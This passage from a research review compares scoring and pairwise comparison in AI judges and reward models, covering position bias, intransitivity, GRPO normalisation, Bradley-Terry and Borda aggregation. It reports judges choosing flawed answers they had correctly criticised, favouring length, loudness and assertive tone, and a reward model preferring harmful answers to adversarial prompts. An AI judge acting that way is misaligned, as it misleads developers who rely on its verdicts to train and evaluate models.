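*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each format agrees with human judgement on two sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench has ordinary answers from different models. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but doesn't follow it. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on both sets and on a third, RewardBench-Chat, which the researchers added as a check.

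| Judge | LLMBar, scored | LLMBar, compared | MT-Bench, scored | MT-Bench, compared | RewardBench, scored | RewardBench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Scoring did better on the adversarial pairs and comparison did better on the ordinary ones. The adversarial gap shrinks as judges improve, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to about two for GPT-4o, which amounts to six pairs out of 319. (The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they report its accuracy in comparisons as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another. If the higher figure is right, Llama had no gap at all.)

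When comparing answers, GPT-3.5 was right 36% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so it systematically favored the more impressive but worse answer. When scoring, it was right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Scoring therefore removed its preference for the bad answer but didn't help it detect the flaw. GPT-4o mini is a better example of scoring detecting the flaw, since it was right 78% of the time when scoring and 68% when comparing.

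LLMBar is also designed to mislead judges. In every pair, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, so any extra weight a judge gives to appearance counts as an error. In ordinary data, the more polished answer is often better, so the same extra weight would do less harm.

The MT-Bench result has the opposite problem. Judges gave whole-number scores, and equal scores counted as a tie, which was marked wrong whenever people had preferred one answer. This probably explains much of GPT-4o's 17-point gap.

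RewardBench-Chat has 358 pairs and no ties. The researchers also replaced the whole-number scores with averages weighted by probability. The gap between comparing and scoring was under four points for GPT-4o. It also narrowed for GPT-4, but grew from 9 points to 12 for GPT-3.5. The pairs are different too, so the change can't be attributed to ties alone. But all four judges still did better when comparing, which suggests that comparison has a real advantage on ordinary answers.

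### Finding the flaw and ignoring it

A judge can choose the worse answer in an adversarial pair because it misses the flaw or because it identifies the flaw and chooses that answer anyway. To find out which, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge, apparently GPT-3.5, to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. Two of the researchers read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge had accurately described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

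In these cases the judge identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. Two authors checked the explanations by hand and may have read some too generously, and a model's stated reasons don't always reveal what caused its verdict. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most of these errors came from missing the flaw.

The researchers designed a method called PREPAIR to deal with this. The judge first analyses each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer. This takes an extra step for each answer, but a developer who compares the same answer many times can reuse its analysis.

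In one example, the instruction was to "generate an example" that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other described a single robot vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary comparison with written reasoning, the judge favoured the list for being more comprehensive. Under PREPAIR, the judge noted in its separate analysis that the instruction had asked for one example, and chose the vacuum cleaner.

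In a control experiment, the judge wrote a separate analysis of each answer while both were in view. The control differs from PREPAIR mainly in that the judge can see the other answer while it reasons.

| Judge | Ordinary comparison | Analyses written with both in view | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
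| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Seeing the other answer during the analysis accounted for nearly all of the difference for the weaker judges, but made no difference for GPT-4o. The weaker judges' result is some of the best evidence that the display itself affects an AI judge, because the judge makes the same kind of choice in every column.

PREPAIR did not help on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench it matched plain comparison for GPT-4o and did two to three points worse for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

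### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied pairs of good answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 tasks, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judged the answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

The scores averaged 9.3 for one set of answers and 9.4 for the other, near the top of the scale. Within a pair, the average gap was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, yet the judges usually picked a winner. Overall, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, but the rate was only about 3% on about half of the tasks and reached 56% on one task.

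Yagubyan concludes that choosing a winner can amplify differences that don't exist, but the data also allow a less pessimistic reading. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points. After averaging 50 scores, two equally good answers would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, so at least some of them reflect a small but real preference that the scores compressed because they were crowded near the top of the scale.

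Yagubyan found no significant overall difference between the two sets of scores across the 29 tasks, but one model could still have been better at some tasks and the other at the rest.

A single score can't reveal margins this small, since its margin of error is about 1.2 points in either direction.

A judge's scores and comparisons agree more often when the scores are finer. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two disagreed about the same pair, including cases where only one was a tie. On a five-point scale, they disagreed on 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and weighted the possible scores by their probabilities, disagreement fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama. Coarse scores therefore accounted for about a fifth of GPT-4o's disagreement and a third of Llama's.

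These rates are far below the 58% that Bansal and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, probably because the *TrustJudge* pairs covered a wider range of quality. The remaining disagreement could come from noise, from seeing the answers together, or from having to choose.

The response scale can matter a great deal even when the display stays the same. Alexander and Kling had models advise households on a cleaner-water policy, and also asked four of them for the highest tax worth paying. Claude Haiku 4.5 named typical maximums between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the policy. In a yes-or-no vote, it approved a $3,000 tax every time, for a household with a lower income. The model saw one policy at a time in both cases, so the contradiction can't come from comparing policies. It might come from the order of the options, since the researchers always listed "No" first.

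### Position bias and circular preferences

Comparisons have two problems that separate scores avoid. One is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The other is intransitivity, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. If each answer has a single fixed score, the scores always order the answers consistently.

Position bias can be hard to tell apart from other preferences. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of 29 tasks. But it had also written all of those answers, so it may have preferred its own style.

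Brocai and Becker (2026) show in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that position bias mostly affects comparisons between texts that people rate similarly. They had six small AI judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, then checked the results against human ratings. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the pairs they had rated closest.

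They argue that these errors do little damage to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer's strength exceeds the other's by Δ, then

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

The left side measures how much more probable the expected verdict is than the opposite one. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger answer should win 52% of the time, so a loss barely changes the estimated strengths. When Δ is 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a loss is strong evidence that something is wrong.

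When the order of the two school texts in a pair was reversed, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' final rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

This is reassuring for ranking answers, but less so for predicting what a model will learn. Random errors on close pairs tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias does not. If a judge settles every close call in favour of the longer answer, its ranking may still be nearly perfect, but a reward model trained on thousands of those close pairs can learn to favour length.

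Intransitivity also arises mostly in close calls. Tripathi and colleagues found it in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o had rates of 2% to 3% when it compared answers in both orders, while Llama 3.1 8B had rates above 20%. Cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, seem to be rare. Brocai and Becker found none, and most of their violations involved ties, where a judge can't separate A from B or B from C but can separate A from C. This is reasonable if the small differences add up.

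A preference between two answers is harder to justify when it depends on a third. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the other two changed places. The two changed places in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced answer appeared. As with Hsee's dictionaries, which answer wins can depend on what else the judge sees.

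### Do stronger judges behave differently?

The distractor experiment used models without built-in reasoning, so its 35% flip rate may not apply to current judges. Newer evidence suggests that reasoning helps, though not in every case. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested judges with irrelevant cues such as an answer's position, the opinion of a majority or the name of a famous AI system. Accuracy was 83% to 91% without a reasoning step and 91% to 94% with one. Those figures exclude a test of answer length, which influenced the judges more.

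Reasoning ability learned on other tasks doesn't always carry over to judging. Wang, Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version's scores and comparisons disagreed in 58.8% of pairs, against 29.7% for the original. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning version's ability to judge. In the *Judgment Distribution* study, reasoning before a verdict made comparisons more accurate but slightly less transitive.

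Judges also differ in which distractions sway them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies by model family, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

Strong judges can still react to irrelevant features. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested judges of recorded speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in both formats. When comparing two copies of the same recording, all five judges that could make comparisons favoured the louder copy, choosing it 54% to 62% of the time with ties counted as half. This preference was much less clear when they scored the copies separately. One judge gave both copies identical scores but still preferred the louder one in comparisons.

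The same judges preferred a more elaborate sentence to a concise one with the same meaning 71% of the time. Human listeners did so only 55% of the time, which could have been chance. Length alone didn't explain the judges' preference, since adding silence to the concise recording or repeating it didn't make them prefer it. When they scored each sentence separately, the judges showed no consistent preference for elaborate ones.

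### How well does evaluability explain the results?

The closest test of joint against separate evaluation in language models concerns money. Marks and Vollberg found that two models distinguished amounts much better when rating them together, and then repeated the experiment with stock prices. A tenfold larger price change raised the rating by a factor of about two to three when a model saw each change alone, compared with nearly ten when it saw them all.

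Seeing the amounts together also changed how the models weighed gains and losses. When rating one amount at a time, both models gave gains more weight than equal losses. When rating all the amounts together, Kimi K2.5 gave losses slightly more weight, and GPT-5-nano weighted the two equally. With stock prices, the emphasis on gains disappeared for both models. The response scale was the same throughout, so a comparison can change how much weight an AI model gives gains relative to losses even when the question stays the same.

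The speech results fit the evaluability hypothesis well. Loudness and elaborate wording are hard to judge without another recording or sentence for comparison, and they mattered mainly when judges compared. Emotion is easier to recognise in a single recording, and it affected the scores of four of the five judges that could score recordings separately.

The results for written answers are more mixed:

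| Quality | Predicted effect of a comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | Gains weight | Wordy text and elaborate speech gained weight |
| Proper use of what the user said earlier, similar to completeness | Gains weight | Comparisons caught many errors that scores missed |
| Following a clear instruction, nearly yes or no | Loses share | Lost weight to an assertive tone |
| Confidence | Loses share, unless it settles a contradiction | Gained weight |
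| Flattery | Could go either way | A polite, encouraging tone gained weight |

Confidence most clearly doesn't fit this explanation. A judge can notice an assertive tone in a single answer, so tone should affect scores as much as comparisons. When two MT-Bench answers contradict each other, a judge might use tone to decide which to believe, but that can't explain the formatting experiment, where the assertive answer broke instructions that the judge could check. Rounding the scores could by itself produce some of the other apparent gains.

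Jeong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on limited attention. They cite research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by relying on part of the information. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two engineers might favour the more fluent speaker even though the other has better technical skills. Checking two answers against several instructions is more work than checking one, and tone is an easy way to decide.

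This would explain why weaker judges did better when they analysed each answer alone before comparing, and why GPT-4o gained nothing from doing so. It doesn't explain why comparisons did better on ordinary answers and in *PersEvalBench*, but evaluability does, since a second answer can reveal what the first one lacks. The two explanations are compatible, because a second answer also gives the judge more to keep track of. Which effect is stronger may depend on how capable the judge is and whether the more attractive answer is also the better one.

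## Can the formats teach different values even when raters are consistent?

The two formats can teach different values even when each rater is consistent, mainly because raters disagree with one another. Pairwise feedback shows how many people prefer an answer, while averaged scores also reflect how strongly they prefer it. A model trained on pairwise choices can therefore favour an answer that a model trained on scores would avoid.

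To separate this effect from the raters' psychology, suppose each rater has a fixed opinion of every answer, whether they see it alone or beside another. They report that opinion when asked for a score, and pick the answer they would score higher when asked to choose.

### Two bad answers and two good ones

Suppose a rater sees two answers about how much of a medicine is safe to take. Both are dangerous, and the rater would score them 1 and 2 out of 7. For another question, the rater sees two excellent answers and would score them 6 and 7. If the rater only picks the better answer in each pair, the data are the same for both pairs, a win for the second answer.

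The Bradley-Terry loss can't tell the two cases apart either. Add any constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x, and it cancels:

−log σ( [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] ) = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Pairwise feedback therefore can't show that both answers are unacceptable, but scores can. When the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the dangerous answers have targets of 0 and 0.17, and the excellent ones 0.83 and 1. A reward model trained on comparisons still gives every answer a number, but the comparisons don't determine how high the numbers for a given prompt should be overall.

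Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, show that a Bradley-Terry reward model can approximate the true reward only up to such a constant. They also see no inherent reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. If a rater compared a dangerous medical answer with an excellent answer to the other question, the constants for the two questions would differ, so they would not cancel.

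Losing the level often does no harm, because the policy has to give some answer to every prompt and only needs to know which is best. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the policy that standard RLHF would reach if it optimised perfectly:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before training, λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies each answer's term and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. In this idealised case, scores and comparisons from one consistent rater can lead to the same policy, even though comparisons don't reveal the overall level of reward.

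The level matters when a developer uses a fixed threshold, for example by training only on answers that score at least 6, or by sending a question to a person when every answer scores below 3. It also matters when none of the answers is acceptable. One way to detect this with pairwise feedback is to add a refusal to the set. If the rater prefers the refusal to both medical answers, the comparisons show that both are worse than not answering.

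### What GRPO does to scores

GRPO, the training method that compares answers within a group, discards the overall level of the rewards. It first subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. It then divides by the standard deviation, which also removes the overall size of the differences. The table shows both steps for groups of two answers scored out of 10.

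| Scores | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 |
| 8 and 9 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 |
| 2 and 9 | −3.5 and 3.5 | −1 and 1 |

Vojnovic and Yun point out that with groups of two, only the order of the scores affects the result. A developer could therefore pay for careful absolute feedback and end up training on what are effectively pairwise choices.

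Larger groups retain more information. Three answers with scores of 1, 6 and 7 get advantages of −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89, while scores of 5, 6 and 7 give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The policy can therefore learn that the answer scoring 1 was far behind the others, but not whether the group as a whole was good. If all the answers have the same score, every advantage is zero, so the policy can't learn whether they were all terrible or all perfect.

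Dividing by the spread can also inflate trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training a model to recommend items, with a reward based on how many of 40 people named each item. A recommendation that matched one person's choice could get the same advantage as one that matched everybody's. The paper presents this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well despite the scaling. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style model. Without the division, training follows the middle column of the table, which keeps the size of the differences but not the level.

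GRPO does not remove a change in attribute weights, because multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the ratio between the weights on attributes such as completeness and tone unchanged. In the earlier worked example, a judge who saw both answers gave X 6.8 and Y 5.8, while a judge who saw one at a time gave X 5.36 and Y 5.8. With only these two answers in the group, GRPO gives X an advantage of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The change in weights reverses the direction of training, and the smaller score gap in the second case does not make the advantage any smaller in size.

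*GDPO* (2026) describes a variant that could undo this particular change by normalising each reward separately before adding them up. Suppose that a judge scores completeness and tone separately and, when seeing one answer at a time, perceives completeness levels of 5.6 and 5 instead of 8 and 5. Normalising within the group turns either pair into 1 and −1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, X then leads 0.2 to −0.2, as it did when the judge saw both answers. But if the judge's completeness scores contain random errors, dividing by their small spread magnifies those errors too.

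### When raters disagree

Suppose that 100 raters judge two answers. Answer A includes a joke that most of them like a little and the rest find offensive. Sixty raters score A 6 and B 5. The other forty score A 1 and B 6. The mean scores are:

A = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0

B = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean, so a reward model trained on the scores favours B. If the same people choose between the answers, A wins by 60 votes to 40. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A winning is 0.6, which means:

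r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A model trained on the choices would learn to tell such jokes, and one trained on the scores would learn to avoid them.

Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.1, A is about 58 times as likely as B under the formula for the ideal policy, so the policy picks A 98% of the time even though raters split 60–40.

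The same arithmetic may explain some of the contradictions in the Alpaca experiment, where Bansal and colleagues took the majority of three choices but the average of three scores. If two raters score A 6 and B 5, the third scores A 1 and B 6, and each chooses the response they scored higher, the majority prefers A but B has the higher average, 5.3 to 4.3. The combined choices and scores then appear to contradict each other even though each rater was consistent.

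### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. They proved that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the other answers to the same prompt. A model trained on scores with squared error instead learns each answer's average utility, meaning how good it is for people on average.

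Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the loss is at its minimum, answers with higher average win rates have higher rewards. This is because each answer's predicted average win rate then equals its real one, and raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

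With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose answer C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which the sixty raters score 4 and the forty score 5.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 4.0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 5.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 4.4 |

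B now has the highest Borda count, so the reward model scores it highest, even though no rater has changed their mind. A still beats B by 60 votes to 40, and the mean scores of A and B are unchanged. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer. So what a model learns from comparisons can depend on which other answers it happened to generate.

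Comparisons pooled from consistent raters can form a cycle, which mean scores never do. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. To match these votes exactly, each winner's reward would have to exceed the loser's by ln 2, or about 0.69. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that this is impossible if each answer has a single reward, because the differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

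Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified when the two formats agree. If disagreement affects every answer equally, like random noise of the same size, Borda count and average utility normally produce the same ranking. The rankings can differ when people disagree about particular answers, such as a joke or political advice.

One example is a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the other users, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. Training on comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grants less, while training on scores would teach it to mention them more, provided the scores reflected how much the information was worth to each user.

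In an experiment with real data, the researchers trained reward models on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, some about which answer was more helpful and the rest about which was less harmful. The reward models' input didn't include which criterion a rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, the reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on the harmlessness data 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The experiment didn't test scores, and averaging scores given for two different purposes could also blur those purposes together.

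### How much can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the two-answer example, rescaling the mean scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.73 for B and 0.5 for A, so a policy that always chooses A falls short by a factor of 1.47.

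They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person makes noisy choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A number β sets how reliably those choices follow the person's utilities. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable, from about 1.08 when β is 1 to 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. When choices are noisy, people with strong preferences pick their favourite more consistently than people with weak ones, so the vote shares contain some information about strength. That information disappears when people always pick their favourite, as the 100 raters did.

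Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, twice the limit. With a constraint on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. Instead of using a single-number reward, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. But it wouldn't help with the joke, because with only two answers it also picks the one with 60 votes.

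These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how well the trained policy satisfied different groups. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 when the policy could serve different coffees to different groups. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing open-ended answers, but the experiment suggests that knowing which group a user belongs to can recover much of the loss without changing the feedback format.

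Richer pairwise data can also help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that when the same person repeats a comparison, how often they pick each option shows how strongly they prefer it. Such data are scarce. In an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on pairs of answers, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Researchers can also record how long people take to decide. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of how people decide, adding response times to choices brings distortion down to 1 as the data grow.

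### Ties and strength of preference

The standard Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so developers often drop ties. This can change how heavily the reward model weights an attribute, even when raters are consistent. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers that differ only in a friendly closing line. Eighty call it a tie, fifteen prefer the answer with the line, and five prefer the one without. If the developer drops the ties, the friendly answer wins 75% of the remaining votes, which gives it a reward advantage of ln 3, or 1.10. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the friendly answer wins 55%, and its advantage is 0.20. Dropping the ties makes the advantage more than five times as large because it removes the evidence that most raters had no preference.

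Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose a loss that can use ties and degrees of preference:

loss = −z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and z is 1 if the first answer is better, 0 if the second is better and 0.5 for a tie. If the first answer is only slightly better, z can be 0.75. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so ties teach the reward model which differences not to reward. In the paper's experiments, including some tied pairs improved the reward model even when the total number of pairs stayed the same.

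Collecting degrees of preference can reverse the result for the joke. If the sixty raters say that A is slightly better (0.75) and the forty say that B is clearly better (0), the average z is 0.45, and B leads by 0.20 instead of trailing by 0.41. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, discarded the two weakest and treated the other two as equal. Under that rule, only the forty votes for B would remain.

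Liu and colleagues, however, intend z to reflect how many people would prefer an answer. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer it. But agreement is a poor substitute for importance, because everyone may agree that an answer without a typo is better even though the typo hardly matters.

Pairwise comparisons don't record how important each improvement is. Suppose that one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. The first model gets one win and the second gets two. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no method using only such comparisons can always pick the model that the developer would prefer, because two developers who disagree about which prompts matter most could still make identical comparisons.

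Their solution keeps the two answers side by side but changes the response scale. Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The researchers then fitted differences in reward to these amounts:

loss = ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

where w is the amount the labeller would pay to get y′ instead of y. The constant c(x) still cancels, so this feedback records how much better one answer is without recording whether either is good. A developer who needs to know the strength of preferences therefore doesn't have to switch to absolute feedback.

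Whitfill and Slocum tested training on the amounts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts and one trained on plain choices favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The model trained on amounts did slightly better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Information about strength seems to have made the model less sensitive to style, although the gain on substance was small.

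### Is one rater's 6 the same as another's?

The argument for using mean scores in the joke example assumes that every rater uses the scale the same way. The forty raters may have disliked the joke only slightly but tend to use the whole scale. If they give a 1 where the others would give a 5, the mean for A on the others' scale is 5.6, and A beats B. The votes stay at 60 to 40, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change which answer they put first. This is the strongest argument for pairwise feedback when raters are consistent.

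Such differences are common. The art experts who judged paintings, for instance, differed widely in how strictly they scored. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining comparisons and ratings, cites research titled "Your 2 is my 1, your 3 is my 9".

A developer can adjust for this by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores. This works if raters differ only in how they use the scale, but it erases any real differences in how much they care. With only the two answers in the example, every rater's scores become 1 and −1, and A again wins by 60 to 40. The adjustment is less crude when each rater scores more answers, but it still assumes everyone's preferences are about equally strong overall.

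Feedback given as amounts of money has a similar problem. Whitfill and Slocum argue that money gives labellers a familiar scale, and they divide each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. That holds for one person's rewards, but dividing several people's amounts by different constants changes how much each person influences the total. Without this division, though, labellers with more money to spend might count for more.

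Averaging scores also rewards exaggeration. A rater who slightly prefers B can give it a 7 and A a 1, which moves the averages much more than an honest 5 and 4 would. In a single comparison, the same rater has only one vote, which limits their influence on each pair. Comparisons can still be manipulated. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, and also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

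Counting votes avoids deciding whether one person's 6 equals another's, but it gives someone who barely cares about the joke as much influence as someone it deeply offends. We can't settle mathematically which method is fairer, because that depends on whether a large benefit to a few people should outweigh a small benefit to many.

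## Do models trained on the two formats behave differently?

Models trained on scores and models trained on comparisons often perform about equally well. Where researchers have found a gap, something besides the format usually differed too, such as the size of the judge or the number of judgements. Most experiments measured how often an evaluator preferred a model's answers, which reveals little about the qualities those answers emphasise.

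### The best-of-64 experiment

In an early test in 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Dropping ties left roughly 25,000 judgements of each kind. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, both by choosing between two answers and by scoring each answer from 1 to 7. A win counted as one point and a tie as half.

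When people chose between answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The score-trained reward model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained reward model's picks won 45.1%, a lead of 5.9 points. When people gave scores instead, the comparison-trained model was slightly behind. Its picks improved on Alpaca by about 4.3 points, while the score-trained model's picks improved by about 5.

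Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. This could happen if judges weigh qualities differently in the two formats. For example, detail might count for more when judges compare answers than when they score them. A reward model trained on comparisons would then pick the more detailed answers from the 64 candidates, and evaluators who compare answers would give that detail more credit than evaluators who score them.

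A simpler possible explanation for the human results is that the comparison-trained reward model picked better answers, but scoring was too coarse to show it. Whole-number scores produce many ties, and counting each tie as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50% and shrinks the gaps between models. The score-trained model led by 0.7 percentage points under scoring, or about four instructions out of 553.

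As with Hsee's dictionaries, the test is whether the gap changes with the format:

change = (45.1 − 39.2) − (4.3 − 5.0) = 6.6 points

If the win rates were independent, the margin of error on this change would be about 8 points either way. The true margin is probably narrower, because both reward models were tested on the same instructions and ties reduce the spread. Even so, the human evaluation alone is weak support for the claim.

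The researchers repeated the experiment in several other ways with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead, so a negative number means the score-trained model won.

| Version of the experiment | Evaluator | Lead when choosing | Lead when scoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, main version | People | 5.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| Best-of-64, smaller reward models | GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | −5.7 | 9.1 |
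| The same, with a Bradley-Terry loss for both | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the picks | GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 |

In the second and third rows, the score-trained model led by 4 to 6 points when responses were scored. Blunt scoring can't explain that lead, so the evaluation format probably matters, at least for GPT-3.5. The third row also separates the effect of the feedback from that of the loss, because the researchers converted the scores into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. About two-thirds of the effect remained.

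But GPT-3.5 was both the teacher and the evaluator in these versions, so any quirk in how it scores could have helped the score-trained model twice. The feedback prompts also differed in more than format, since GPT-3.5 was told to think step by step when scoring but to print only its choice when comparing.

The last row is the most relevant to trained models because it involves fine-tuning, whereas best-of-64 selection leaves the policy unchanged. The researchers used each reward model to pick answers to 5,000 instructions, fine-tuned Alpaca on those answers, and sampled one new answer per test instruction. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Alpaca's win rate rose from 36.9% to 42.0% with the score-trained reward model and 43.3% with the comparison-trained one. The difference between the two reward models was small enough to be due to chance.

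### Training against a judge that scores or compares

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against both absolute and pairwise judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their "gold-standard" judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, either scored answers from 0 to 9 or chose between two. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its verdicts, then used GRPO to train policies against the smaller judges.

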